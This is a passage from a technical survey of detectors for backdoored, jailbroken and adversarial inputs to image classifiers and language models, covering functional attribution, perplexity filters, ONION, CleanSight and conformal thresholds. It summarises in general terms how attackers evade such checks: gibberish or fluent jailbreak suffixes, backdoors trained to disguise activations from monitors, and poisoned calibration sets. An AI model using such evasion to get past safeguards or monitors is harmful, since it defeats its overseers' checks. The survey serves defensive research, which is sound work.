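| Triggered test image | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0 |

The underlying quantity is a covariance. For a test input x with predicted label ŷ and a set D of trusted reference inputs z, the score is

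A(x) = average over z in D of Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and w ranges over the sampled weights. A is high for normal inputs, so the anomaly score is −A. In practice Keenan and colleagues replace the covariance with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The loss on an anomalous input often swings widely as the weights move, and a wide swing can produce a large covariance even when the two traces match poorly.

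For image classifiers, a class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, so a clean image of a ship only has to resemble other ships. Another version uses the concordance correlation, which also penalises differences between two traces in their average or amount of variation.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why the traces should differ. A direction in weight space is sharp if a small move along it changes the loss on trusted inputs a lot, and flat if the loss barely changes. A backdoor has to leave the model's behaviour on clean inputs almost intact, or the model's owner would notice the loss of accuracy. Training should therefore store the backdoor mostly in flat directions, while ordinary recognition depends mostly on sharp ones.

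Suppose a model has only two weights. The loss on clean inputs depends on the first, and the loss on triggered inputs depends on the second. The random walk moves the two weights independently, so clean traces correlate with one another but not with triggered traces. The mathematical version approximates the covariance as

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss and describes which directions are sharp. The expression is zero when one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones. Real gradients overlap, and Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition under which detection still works: a certain ratio has to exceed 1.

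The paper tests the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights trained on downsized images of handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, while the same share took 1,605 directions for triggered inputs. The ratio was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. The derivation assumes that no direction is perfectly flat. This is false for large networks, and the paper offers the derivation as intuition for them.

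The argument covers backdoors much better than adversarial examples, which don't need a hidden rule that training might have stored in flat directions.

### Results on image backdoors

The main test uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Keenan and colleagues report a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the loss of accuracy on clean images:

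DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and a perfect one has a DER of 1. The rating treats a rejected clean image as an error, so false alarms lower it. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the averages over 25 combinations of attack and dataset were:

| Dataset | STRIP | TeCo | Online, concordance | Online, class-clustered | Offline |
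|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.914 | 0.831 | 0.965 |
| All 25 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.972 |

The last three columns are versions of functional attribution. STRIP was the best of the seven existing defences overall, scoring 0.095 below the best online version. On CIFAR-10, ANP, which removes suspicious neurons from the model, scored 0.931 and nearly matched the concordance version. Functional attribution's advantage shrank when the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. The best online version averaged 0.63 in that setting, compared with 0.59 for the strongest competing defence.

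A defence can have a DER of 0.928 and still reduce clean accuracy by more than many owners would accept. If the trigger originally worked every time, that score could mean catching 95% of triggered images while losing about nine percentage points of clean accuracy.

Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold after seeing the results, taking whichever value gave the highest DER. A deployed defender can't do this without knowing which inputs carry a trigger, so the ratings show what the scores could achieve with an ideal threshold. STRIP and TeCo had the same advantage, which keeps the comparison between detectors fair. The five defences that repair or retrain the model did not, because their ratings came from a public leaderboard that used default settings. With the best threshold, a detector can never have a DER below 0.5, since it could flag nothing, whereas one of the repair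 methods had a DER of 0.02 against WaNet on GTSRB.

### Scoring one input or many

The online versions compute each input's score only from its correlations with trusted inputs. The offline version also uses the correlations among the test inputs. It converts every correlation into a distance (1 minus the correlation), then uses UMAP to place all the inputs on a low-dimensional map where similar ones lie close together. An input's anomaly score is its average distance on this map to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

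Triggered images rely on the same backdoor, so their traces resemble one another and form a separate cluster. This makes them easier to find, but the cluster forms only when there are many of them. The CIFAR-10 test mixed 4,500 triggered images with 5,000 clean ones. A single triggered image would not form a cluster, so the 0.972 in the table is of little use for estimating the chance of catching one. Like SCR, the offline version is therefore better suited to reviewing stored data.

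### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues measured AUROC for single inputs and compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. The four were the Mahalanobis distance; Mahalanobis++, which first rescales the activations to a common length; TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer; and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which scores an input by how poorly it reconstructs the activations. Every trigger made the model give the same three-word hostile reply. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. Another was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the user's job.

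An attacker who controls training can also make a model's activations look normal when the trigger is present. The last row shows the results for a model trained this way to evade a Mahalanobis detector.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
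| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution stayed at 0.98 or above in every test, while the activation scores lost much of their accuracy on the last two models. But the disguised model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who tried to make the loss traces look normal.

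The identical replies are another reason for caution, because the traces record the loss on the model's own output. Regardless of what caused the reply, the loss on a short stock phrase may respond to changed weights differently from the loss on a long, varied answer. Harmless prompts that legitimately lead to the same short reply would be a good control.

One further experiment avoids this problem. Keenan and colleagues used a model that labels sums "True" or "False", correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. The offline version separated the two characters perfectly, but every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston and colleagues had found that activation detectors could use these names as a shortcut, and that detection usually became harder with a wider range of names. Arithmetic is also the easy case, since Johnston and colleagues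 got an AUROC of 1.000 on addition with the Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3.1 8B, even with the extra names and harder questions.

### Results on adversarial examples

Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on adversarial examples against one honestly trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Its detection AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks), 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for FGSM.

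All four figures come from the offline version, so they apply to batches that contain many attacked images. The paper gives no online figures for these attacks, no TPR at a fixed FPR and no comparison with harmless noisy images. It calls the evidence on adversarial examples preliminary, which seems right because that evidence covers only one classifier and one dataset.

The method also reacts to unfamiliar images that nobody has tampered with. In a standard test of telling CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images, a modified online version had an AUROC of 0.865 when the other images looked similar and 0.904 when they looked very different. These results are respectable for that task, but they also mean extra false alarms for an owner who only wants to catch tampering.

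### Cost and trusted data

Functional attribution is expensive because the model has to process every input again at each sampled setting of the weights. Keenan and colleagues timed it on one H100, a high-end graphics processor:

| Model | Method | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | STRIP | 0.003 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | TeCo | 0.064 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | Functional attribution, 2,000 steps | 0.12 seconds |
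| Gemma 2 2B | Activation detectors | about 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 steps | 26 seconds |

For images, 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000 and took about 0.015 seconds per input, averaged over large batches that shared one random walk. A defender who receives inputs one at a time must either repeat the walk for each input or store the sampled weights. If the walk changes all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, storing 1,000 copies at two bytes per weight would take about 16 terabytes. Both options require the model's weights and gradients, so the defender can't use this method on a model rented through an interface that returns only answers.

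The reference set can be small. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended-picture backdoor, the class-clustered version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 reference images, though the random walk used a separate set of 2,500 clean images. Contaminating the reference set harms detection more than shrinking it. When 5% of the reference images carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-clustered version and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average. Reference images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

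Keenan and colleagues suggest using functional attribution as a second stage. A fast activation detector with a low threshold would screen every input, and functional attribution would be run only on the inputs it flagged. If the first stage flags 5% of inputs, the average time per input for Gemma 2 2B falls from 12 seconds to about 0.7 seconds, provided the defender can still process the flagged inputs in batches. This can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage missed, and the first stage is most likely to miss attacks when the model's activations are disguised.

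## Scoring prompts to language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. An attacker usually wants the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and a prompt that achieves this is called a jailbreak. A well-known method, published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2023, uses a model's gradients to search for about 20 tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. These suffixes usually look like gibberish.

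### Why text has no small perturbation

The perturbation budget ε has no obvious counterpart in text, because an attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check prompts before the model reads them, so an attacker has little reason to keep changes small enough to go unnoticed. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead. The suffix attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

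A defender can instead measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, but honest users often write improbable text too. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity (a measure of improbability) of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity only to 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

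### Calculating perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x of t tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "write a short poem" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, or 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. Now suppose an attacker adds four odd tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001:

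| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest perplexity in any four-token window |
|---|---|---|
| "write a short poem" | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The same phrase plus four odd tokens | 211 | 10,000 |
| 96 equally ordinary tokens plus four odd tokens | 6.1 | 10,000 |

A filter that averages over the whole text can miss a few odd tokens in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. A window filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest score. The window can slide one token at a time, or the defender can cut the prompt into consecutive chunks, which takes less compute but may split a short attack between two chunks.

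### Thresholds and false alarms

Jain and colleagues tested a whole-prompt perplexity filter and one that uses 10-token windows on five chat models, using each model to score its own prompts. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among requests without a suffix from AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so they needed no examples of the suffix attack. Both filters caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes.

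False alarms were common. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter had an average false positive rate of 6.3%, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% across the five models. The window filter averaged 8.9% and reached 16.2% on one model. The reference prompts probably contributed, because a list of short harmful requests doesn't cover the variety of things people ask. Ordinary traffic would be a better source for the threshold.

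Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2 and chose a threshold of about 1,000, but they tuned it on labelled attacks. They didn't publish an FPR, but their F2 scores (like F1, but with more weight on TPR) at a lower threshold of 400 imply about 270 false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, or about 1%.

They reduced false alarms further with a classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length. Suffix attacks are fairly long, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, and its F2 scores imply at most about two false alarms. They trained it on labelled attacks, so it isn't unsupervised.

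Neither paper gives a separate FPR for code or for languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or non-English words, and some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar warning about code, web addresses and mathematics. A defender whose users write in code or languages other than English would have to measure the FPR on their prompts separately. One-word replies such as "yes" also need their own rule, because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from and returned no perplexity.

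### Fluent attacks

Perplexity filters can miss malicious text that is fluent, such as a jailbreak written as a story that asks the model to play a character. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

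Fluent attacks can have lower perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared malicious documents with clean ones that a model might retrieve to answer questions. On one dataset, the malicious documents had an average perplexity of 12.2 and the clean ones 29.0. The clean documents' perplexity varied so widely that the AUROC was only 0.548.

Gibberish suffixes are easier to detect until the attacker adapts. Jain and colleagues found it difficult to produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective with the search method available in 2023. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported adapted suffixes with perplexities well below those of natural prompts.

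### Finding a trigger by removing words

A text backdoor often uses a rare, meaningless word as its trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for such a word by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". If the sentence has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 60 without "cf" and rises to 310 without "really", then "cf" scores 240 and "really" scores −10. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. Setting the threshold requires no attack examples, because Qi and colleagues make it as low as they can without hurting the classifier's accuracy on clean validation sentences.

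ONION cleans text reasonably well. In the paper's experiments, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point.

ONION's word-removal threshold would work much less well for detecting triggered inputs than for cleaning them. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns ONION into a detector by treating a large change in perplexity as a sign of a poisoned input. In Qi and colleagues' most detailed test, on film reviews, ONION removed at least one word from 709 of 912 triggered sentences and from 524 of 1,821 clean ones. Flagging every sentence that lost a word would give a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 29%. Removing a rare but harmless word seldom changes the classifier's answer, so a threshold that works for cleaning can still cause far too many false alarms. *RAP* (2021) instead set ONION's threshold by allowing a fixed share of false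 rejections, between 0.5% and 5%.

Deleting single words also works poorly when the trigger is a fluent sentence, because the rest of the sentence remains. On the film reviews, an inserted sentence still worked about 76% of the time against one of the classifiers, compared with 38% for a rare word. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that ONION missed most triggers that preserved the sentence's structure. Long prompts also require a lot of computation, since a prompt of 1,000 words needs 1,001 perplexity calculations.

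Functional attribution, described in the previous section, can detect subtler text triggers but takes many seconds per prompt.

### Triggers in images given to a language model

Some language models also accept pictures, which they convert into visual tokens and process together with the words of the prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* that a trigger in the picture draws attention away from the words. Their defence, CleanSight, detects this shift.

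For each attention head in three middle layers, CleanSight divides the attention on the visual tokens by the attention on the prompt's tokens. It measures this at the position from which the model generates its next token. The ratios form a list s, and the anomaly score is

d(s) = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖₂

where μ and σ hold each ratio's mean and standard deviation on clean inputs. Suppose two heads both have a clean mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a triggered picture raises their ratios to 1.5 and 0.6, they are 10 and 1 standard deviations above normal, and the score is √101, or about 10. The defender sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 200 clean samples.

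Zhang and colleagues show AUROC only in graphs, where it is close to 1 in the middle layers for every attack. They do give error rates for a backdoored LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Each cell gives TPR and then FPR:

| Share of fine-tuning data poisoned | BadNets patch | Blended picture | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 5% | 100% / 2% |
| 10% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 1% |
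| 1% | 100% / 4% | 97% / 1% | 97% / 7% |

The FPR should be about 1%, but it is higher in most of these tests. One likely reason is that only two or three of the 200 clean samples lie near the 99th percentile, so the threshold is imprecise. False alarms do fairly little harm here, because when CleanSight flags an input, the model still answers but ignores the visual tokens that receive the most attention.

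Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the attention ratios or the anomaly score close to normal. CleanSight still caught 92% to 100% of the triggered inputs, with an FPR of up to 4%. All these tests used triggers in the image, so they don't show whether CleanSight would detect triggers in the text.

### Learning what safe prompts look like

Fluent jailbreaks have led researchers to score a prompt's meaning instead of its wording. Several recent detectors learn from safe prompts alone and flag anything unlike them. These detectors target harmful requests in general, including undisguised ones, so their true positive rate is not strictly a detection rate for manipulated inputs.

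*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, which learns from about 40,000 safe English prompts. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each encoder, T3 calculates four measures of where a new prompt's embedding lies relative to the safe ones, such as how many safe prompts have it in their immediate neighbourhood. It then models the resulting 12 numbers with either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data.

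No harmful examples enter the fitting, so all the test sets are new to the detector. These are the results for the support vector version:

| Harmful test set | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |

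T3 does best where the harmful text also differs from the safe prompts in other ways. The safe prompts are instructions and questions, so a detector could separate them from tweets by format alone. The same problem affects the paper's results for other languages. T3's AUROC was at least 0.976 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark, but the safe examples came from an English-language collection, so the detector may have been responding to the fact that a prompt was in Japanese, for example. Ruling this out would require harmless Japanese prompts. T3's AUROC of 0.995 on harmful code requests has the same weakness.

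A second difficulty is that two of the four measures depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so the same attack could score differently when it is alone in ordinary traffic than when it is in a batch full of similar attacks.

Other detectors use the model's activations. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these probabilities for safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. On three models, the average AUROC over six jailbreak methods not used in fitting was between 0.970 and 0.984. These are the best jailbreak results here, but the layer classifiers need labelled harmful requests, though not labelled jailbreaks.

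Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use no harmful examples. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and group about 206,000 safe examples into clusters. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, keeps only the features most often active in safe data and measures a prompt's distance to the nearest cluster centre. A second version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores prompts by their reconstruction error.

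The tests covered harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks from eight attack methods. Averaging the published results over the five larger models gives:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| Classifier trained on labelled harmful data | 0.99 | 94% |

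The new methods barely improve on an ordinary Gaussian mixture, and all four unsupervised detectors miss far more attacks than the classifier trained with labels. They also use the activations at the last token of the model's response, so they can withhold an answer only after the model has generated it.

Unfamiliar benign text caused a larger problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of benign data that the detector had not been fitted on, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, and its FPR on benign data ranged from 12% to 92%. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 and cut the FPR to 4.1% or less. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new benign data, so the adjusted detector is no longer unsupervised.

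## Setting the alarm threshold from clean data

The defender must pick a threshold τ before any of the scores described so far can raise an alarm. The FPR depends only on how clean inputs score, so a defender who has never seen an attack can still set τ to achieve a chosen FPR. They can't estimate the TPR from clean data, however, because it depends on the attacks.

### Holding out a calibration set

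The defender splits the clean reference set in two, fits the detector on one part, and scores the other part, called the calibration set. For a target FPR of 1%, the threshold τ is roughly the 99th percentile of the calibration scores.

The clean data must be split into fitting and calibration sets because detectors usually give lower scores to the inputs they were fitted on than to new clean inputs. In Feinman and colleagues' density score, for example, a fitted input counts as its own closest neighbour, which raises its estimated density and so lowers its anomaly score. A threshold based on such scores would be too low, and the detector would flag too many new clean inputs. The same problem arises if the defender uses the calibration scores to choose a layer or tune a setting.

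Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give an exact version of the quantile rule. With n calibration scores, an input with score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags it if p is no larger than the target FPR. With n = 999 and a target of 1%, the number of calibration scores at or above s can be at most 9. The detector therefore flags anything that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

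The rule works because a new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its probability of ranking in the top ten is 10/1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, whereas DetectViT's threshold of three standard deviations relies on the scores being normally distributed.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). That is 3.2% for 30 inputs, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Ties also limit the rule, as with SCALE-UP, which has only six possible scores. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. If 10% of clean images share the top score, the noise restores the 1% FPR, but only by flagging a random tenth of the tied images. If 90% of triggered images also have the top score, only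 a tenth of those are flagged, so the TPR is 9%.

### How far the FPR can be from its target

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. Any one defender has a single set, whose tenth-highest score may be unusually high or low. Bates and colleagues cite a result that gives the spread exactly. For continuous scores, the FPR actually obtained follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. For a 1% target:

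| Calibration inputs | Flag when at most this many score as high | Standard deviation of the FPR | Middle 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 999 calibration inputs, the FPR has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. A defender who has promised to stay below 1% can flag an input only when at most 5 calibration scores are as high as its own. This stricter rule keeps the FPR within 1% with a probability of about 93%, but it misses more attacks. Bates and colleagues also derive corrections that cover every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

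CleanSight set its threshold from 200 clean samples, and with that many the FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Chance in the calibration set could plausibly produce an FPR of 2%, but it is unlikely to explain the 7% in CleanSight's worst test.

### Thresholds for each class

An overall FPR of 1% can hide large differences between classes. If half of all clean inputs are classified as cars and half as cats, the FPR could be 0.2% for cars and 1.8% for cats.

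In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train their detector on attacks but set its thresholds from clean data only. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores for inputs with that prediction. A class with fewer than 20 calibration inputs uses the overall threshold instead. The false positive rate on clean test images averaged between 5.13% and 5.55% on three datasets, close to the 5% target.

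Using a separate threshold for each class leaves fewer calibration inputs per threshold. If 999 inputs divide evenly among ten classes, each class has about 100, and the standard deviation of its FPR is about 1 percentage point. Separate thresholds also change which classes the missed attacks fall in. A class whose clean images score high gets a high threshold, so an attacker who can choose which wrong label the model outputs has a better chance of evading detection by targeting that class.

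### When clean inputs change

The ranking argument assumes that calibration inputs and future clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A new camera, a new group of users or the first snow of winter breaks exchangeability. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that calibration and test scores may then have different distributions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

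Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and τ gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%. If winter raises all scores by 1, the FPR rises to 9.2%. If a better camera lowers all scores by 1, the FPR drops to 0.04%, but the TPR falls to 61%. Whoever handles the alarms will notice the extra false alarms in winter but can easily miss the drop in detection with the new camera, so an unexplained drop in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise.

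The remedy is to recalibrate the threshold on recent clean inputs, but someone has to verify that they are clean. A defender who sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from all of last week's traffic will flag about 1% of new inputs, even if a fifth of them are malicious.

### When the calibration set contains attacks

Bashari and colleagues found that a contaminated calibration set usually lowers both the FPR and detection power, because attacks in the set tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold.

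Attacked images in the calibration set can lower the TPR even if every attacked image scores higher than every clean one. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration images are attacked. The threshold, which is the tenth-highest score, then comes from an attacked image, and a new attack of the same kind exceeds it with probability 10/21, or 48%. With 50 attacked images, the TPR is 20%.

Discarding the highest scores without checking them causes the opposite error. If the calibration set was clean and the defender removes the top ten, the new threshold is the nineteenth-highest of the original scores, and the expected FPR is 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check only the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50, and remove the confirmed outliers. Checking is harder for adversarial images than for fraudulent bank transactions, because a person may not see the perturbation. The checker may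 have to rely on where the image came from or whether the classifier misclassified it.

This result has an exception when the contaminating inputs score lower than genuine clean ones, because the threshold then falls and the FPR rises. An attacker who can add to the calibration set could fill half of it with very ordinary images, which score low, and roughly double the FPR.

### Base rates

A 1% FPR sounds low, but attacks are usually much rarer than clean inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are malicious, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%:

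| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious inputs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 clean inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. A person would need 168 hours to review them all at a minute each. For half the alarms to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean input in 11,000. A conformal p-value can't get that low with fewer than about 11,000 calibration inputs, and a stable threshold would need many times more.

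A defender can also set a limit directly on the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within the limit on average over calibration sets.

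The procedure still needs small p-values to flag anything, though. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. To flag anything among a million inputs at a 10% limit, the procedure would need at least 10,000 inputs with that p-value. About 1,000 clean inputs and at most 100 attacks would have it, so the procedure would flag nothing.

### Testing a batch of inputs

If an attacker sends many inputs, weak evidence from each may add up. Simply combining the inputs' p-values is risky because an unlucky calibration set distorts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which JTLA uses across layers, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set.

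A two-sample test avoids this problem by comparing the batch directly with a set of clean inputs. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which EPS-AD also uses. With a kernel k that gives the similarity of two inputs, clean inputs x and x′, and batch inputs y and y′, it is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group but 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. MMD² is close to zero when both groups come from the same source.

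The defender sets the threshold with a permutation test. They pool the batch with the reference inputs, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the statistic, repeating this perhaps 100 times. For a 5% significance level, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the recalculated values. If the batch is clean and exchangeable with the reference inputs, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

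MMD needs fairly large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, published in June, argue that it mainly detects a shift in the average features, whereas adversarial examples often change how the features vary. Their test combines two other statistics, both based on the classifier's features:

- Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features spread in the batch and in the clean set.
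- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds slight random noise to each input 200 times, records how its features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two groups.

USAD weights the two statistics by how much they vary and overlap on clean data, then applies a permutation test. The table gives its power, the share of attacked batches flagged, at a 5% significance level. The attacks are PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, and every image in an attacked batch is adversarial. SAMMD is an earlier MMD test on classifier features, and MMD-DUAL combines several kernels.

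| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive PGD attack | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

In the last row, the attacker has full access to the test and lowers its statistic while fooling the classifier. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 from a different adaptive attack, in the style of Carlini and Wagner. That attack optimised each image for 200 steps, while the paper's general setting for iterative attacks such as PGD is five, so the 81.8% may be partly due to a weak attack.

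Power also falls quickly when clean inputs dilute the attack. With ε = 8/255 and 100 reference images, Zhou and colleagues found:

| Share of batch that is adversarial | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When the adversarial share of a batch halves, the test needs about four times as much data to keep the same power. The effective amount of data is nm/(n + m) for n reference inputs and a batch of m, so with n = 100 it stays below 100 however large the batch is. A defender who expects only a small share of each batch to be adversarial therefore has to enlarge the reference set as well as the batch.

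In the base-rate example, a million inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, and testing each batch at the 5% level produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the 100 attacks are scattered among the inputs, nearly all of them will be the only attack in their batch, making up 2% of it. USAD flagged such batches at the same 5% rate as clean ones. If one account sends all 100 attacks and the defender groups inputs by account, the same test could catch them easily. How the defender groups inputs may matter more than which statistic the test uses.

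Harmless drift also triggers batch tests. When Zhou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the two statistics flagged 7.77% and 9.75% of its clean batches instead of 5%. After they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of those batches triggered an alarm, each statistic still caught more than 99% of fully adversarial PGD batches. A defender with examples of ordinary drift can set thresholds the same way, without labelled attacks.

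### What a batch test can't say about one input

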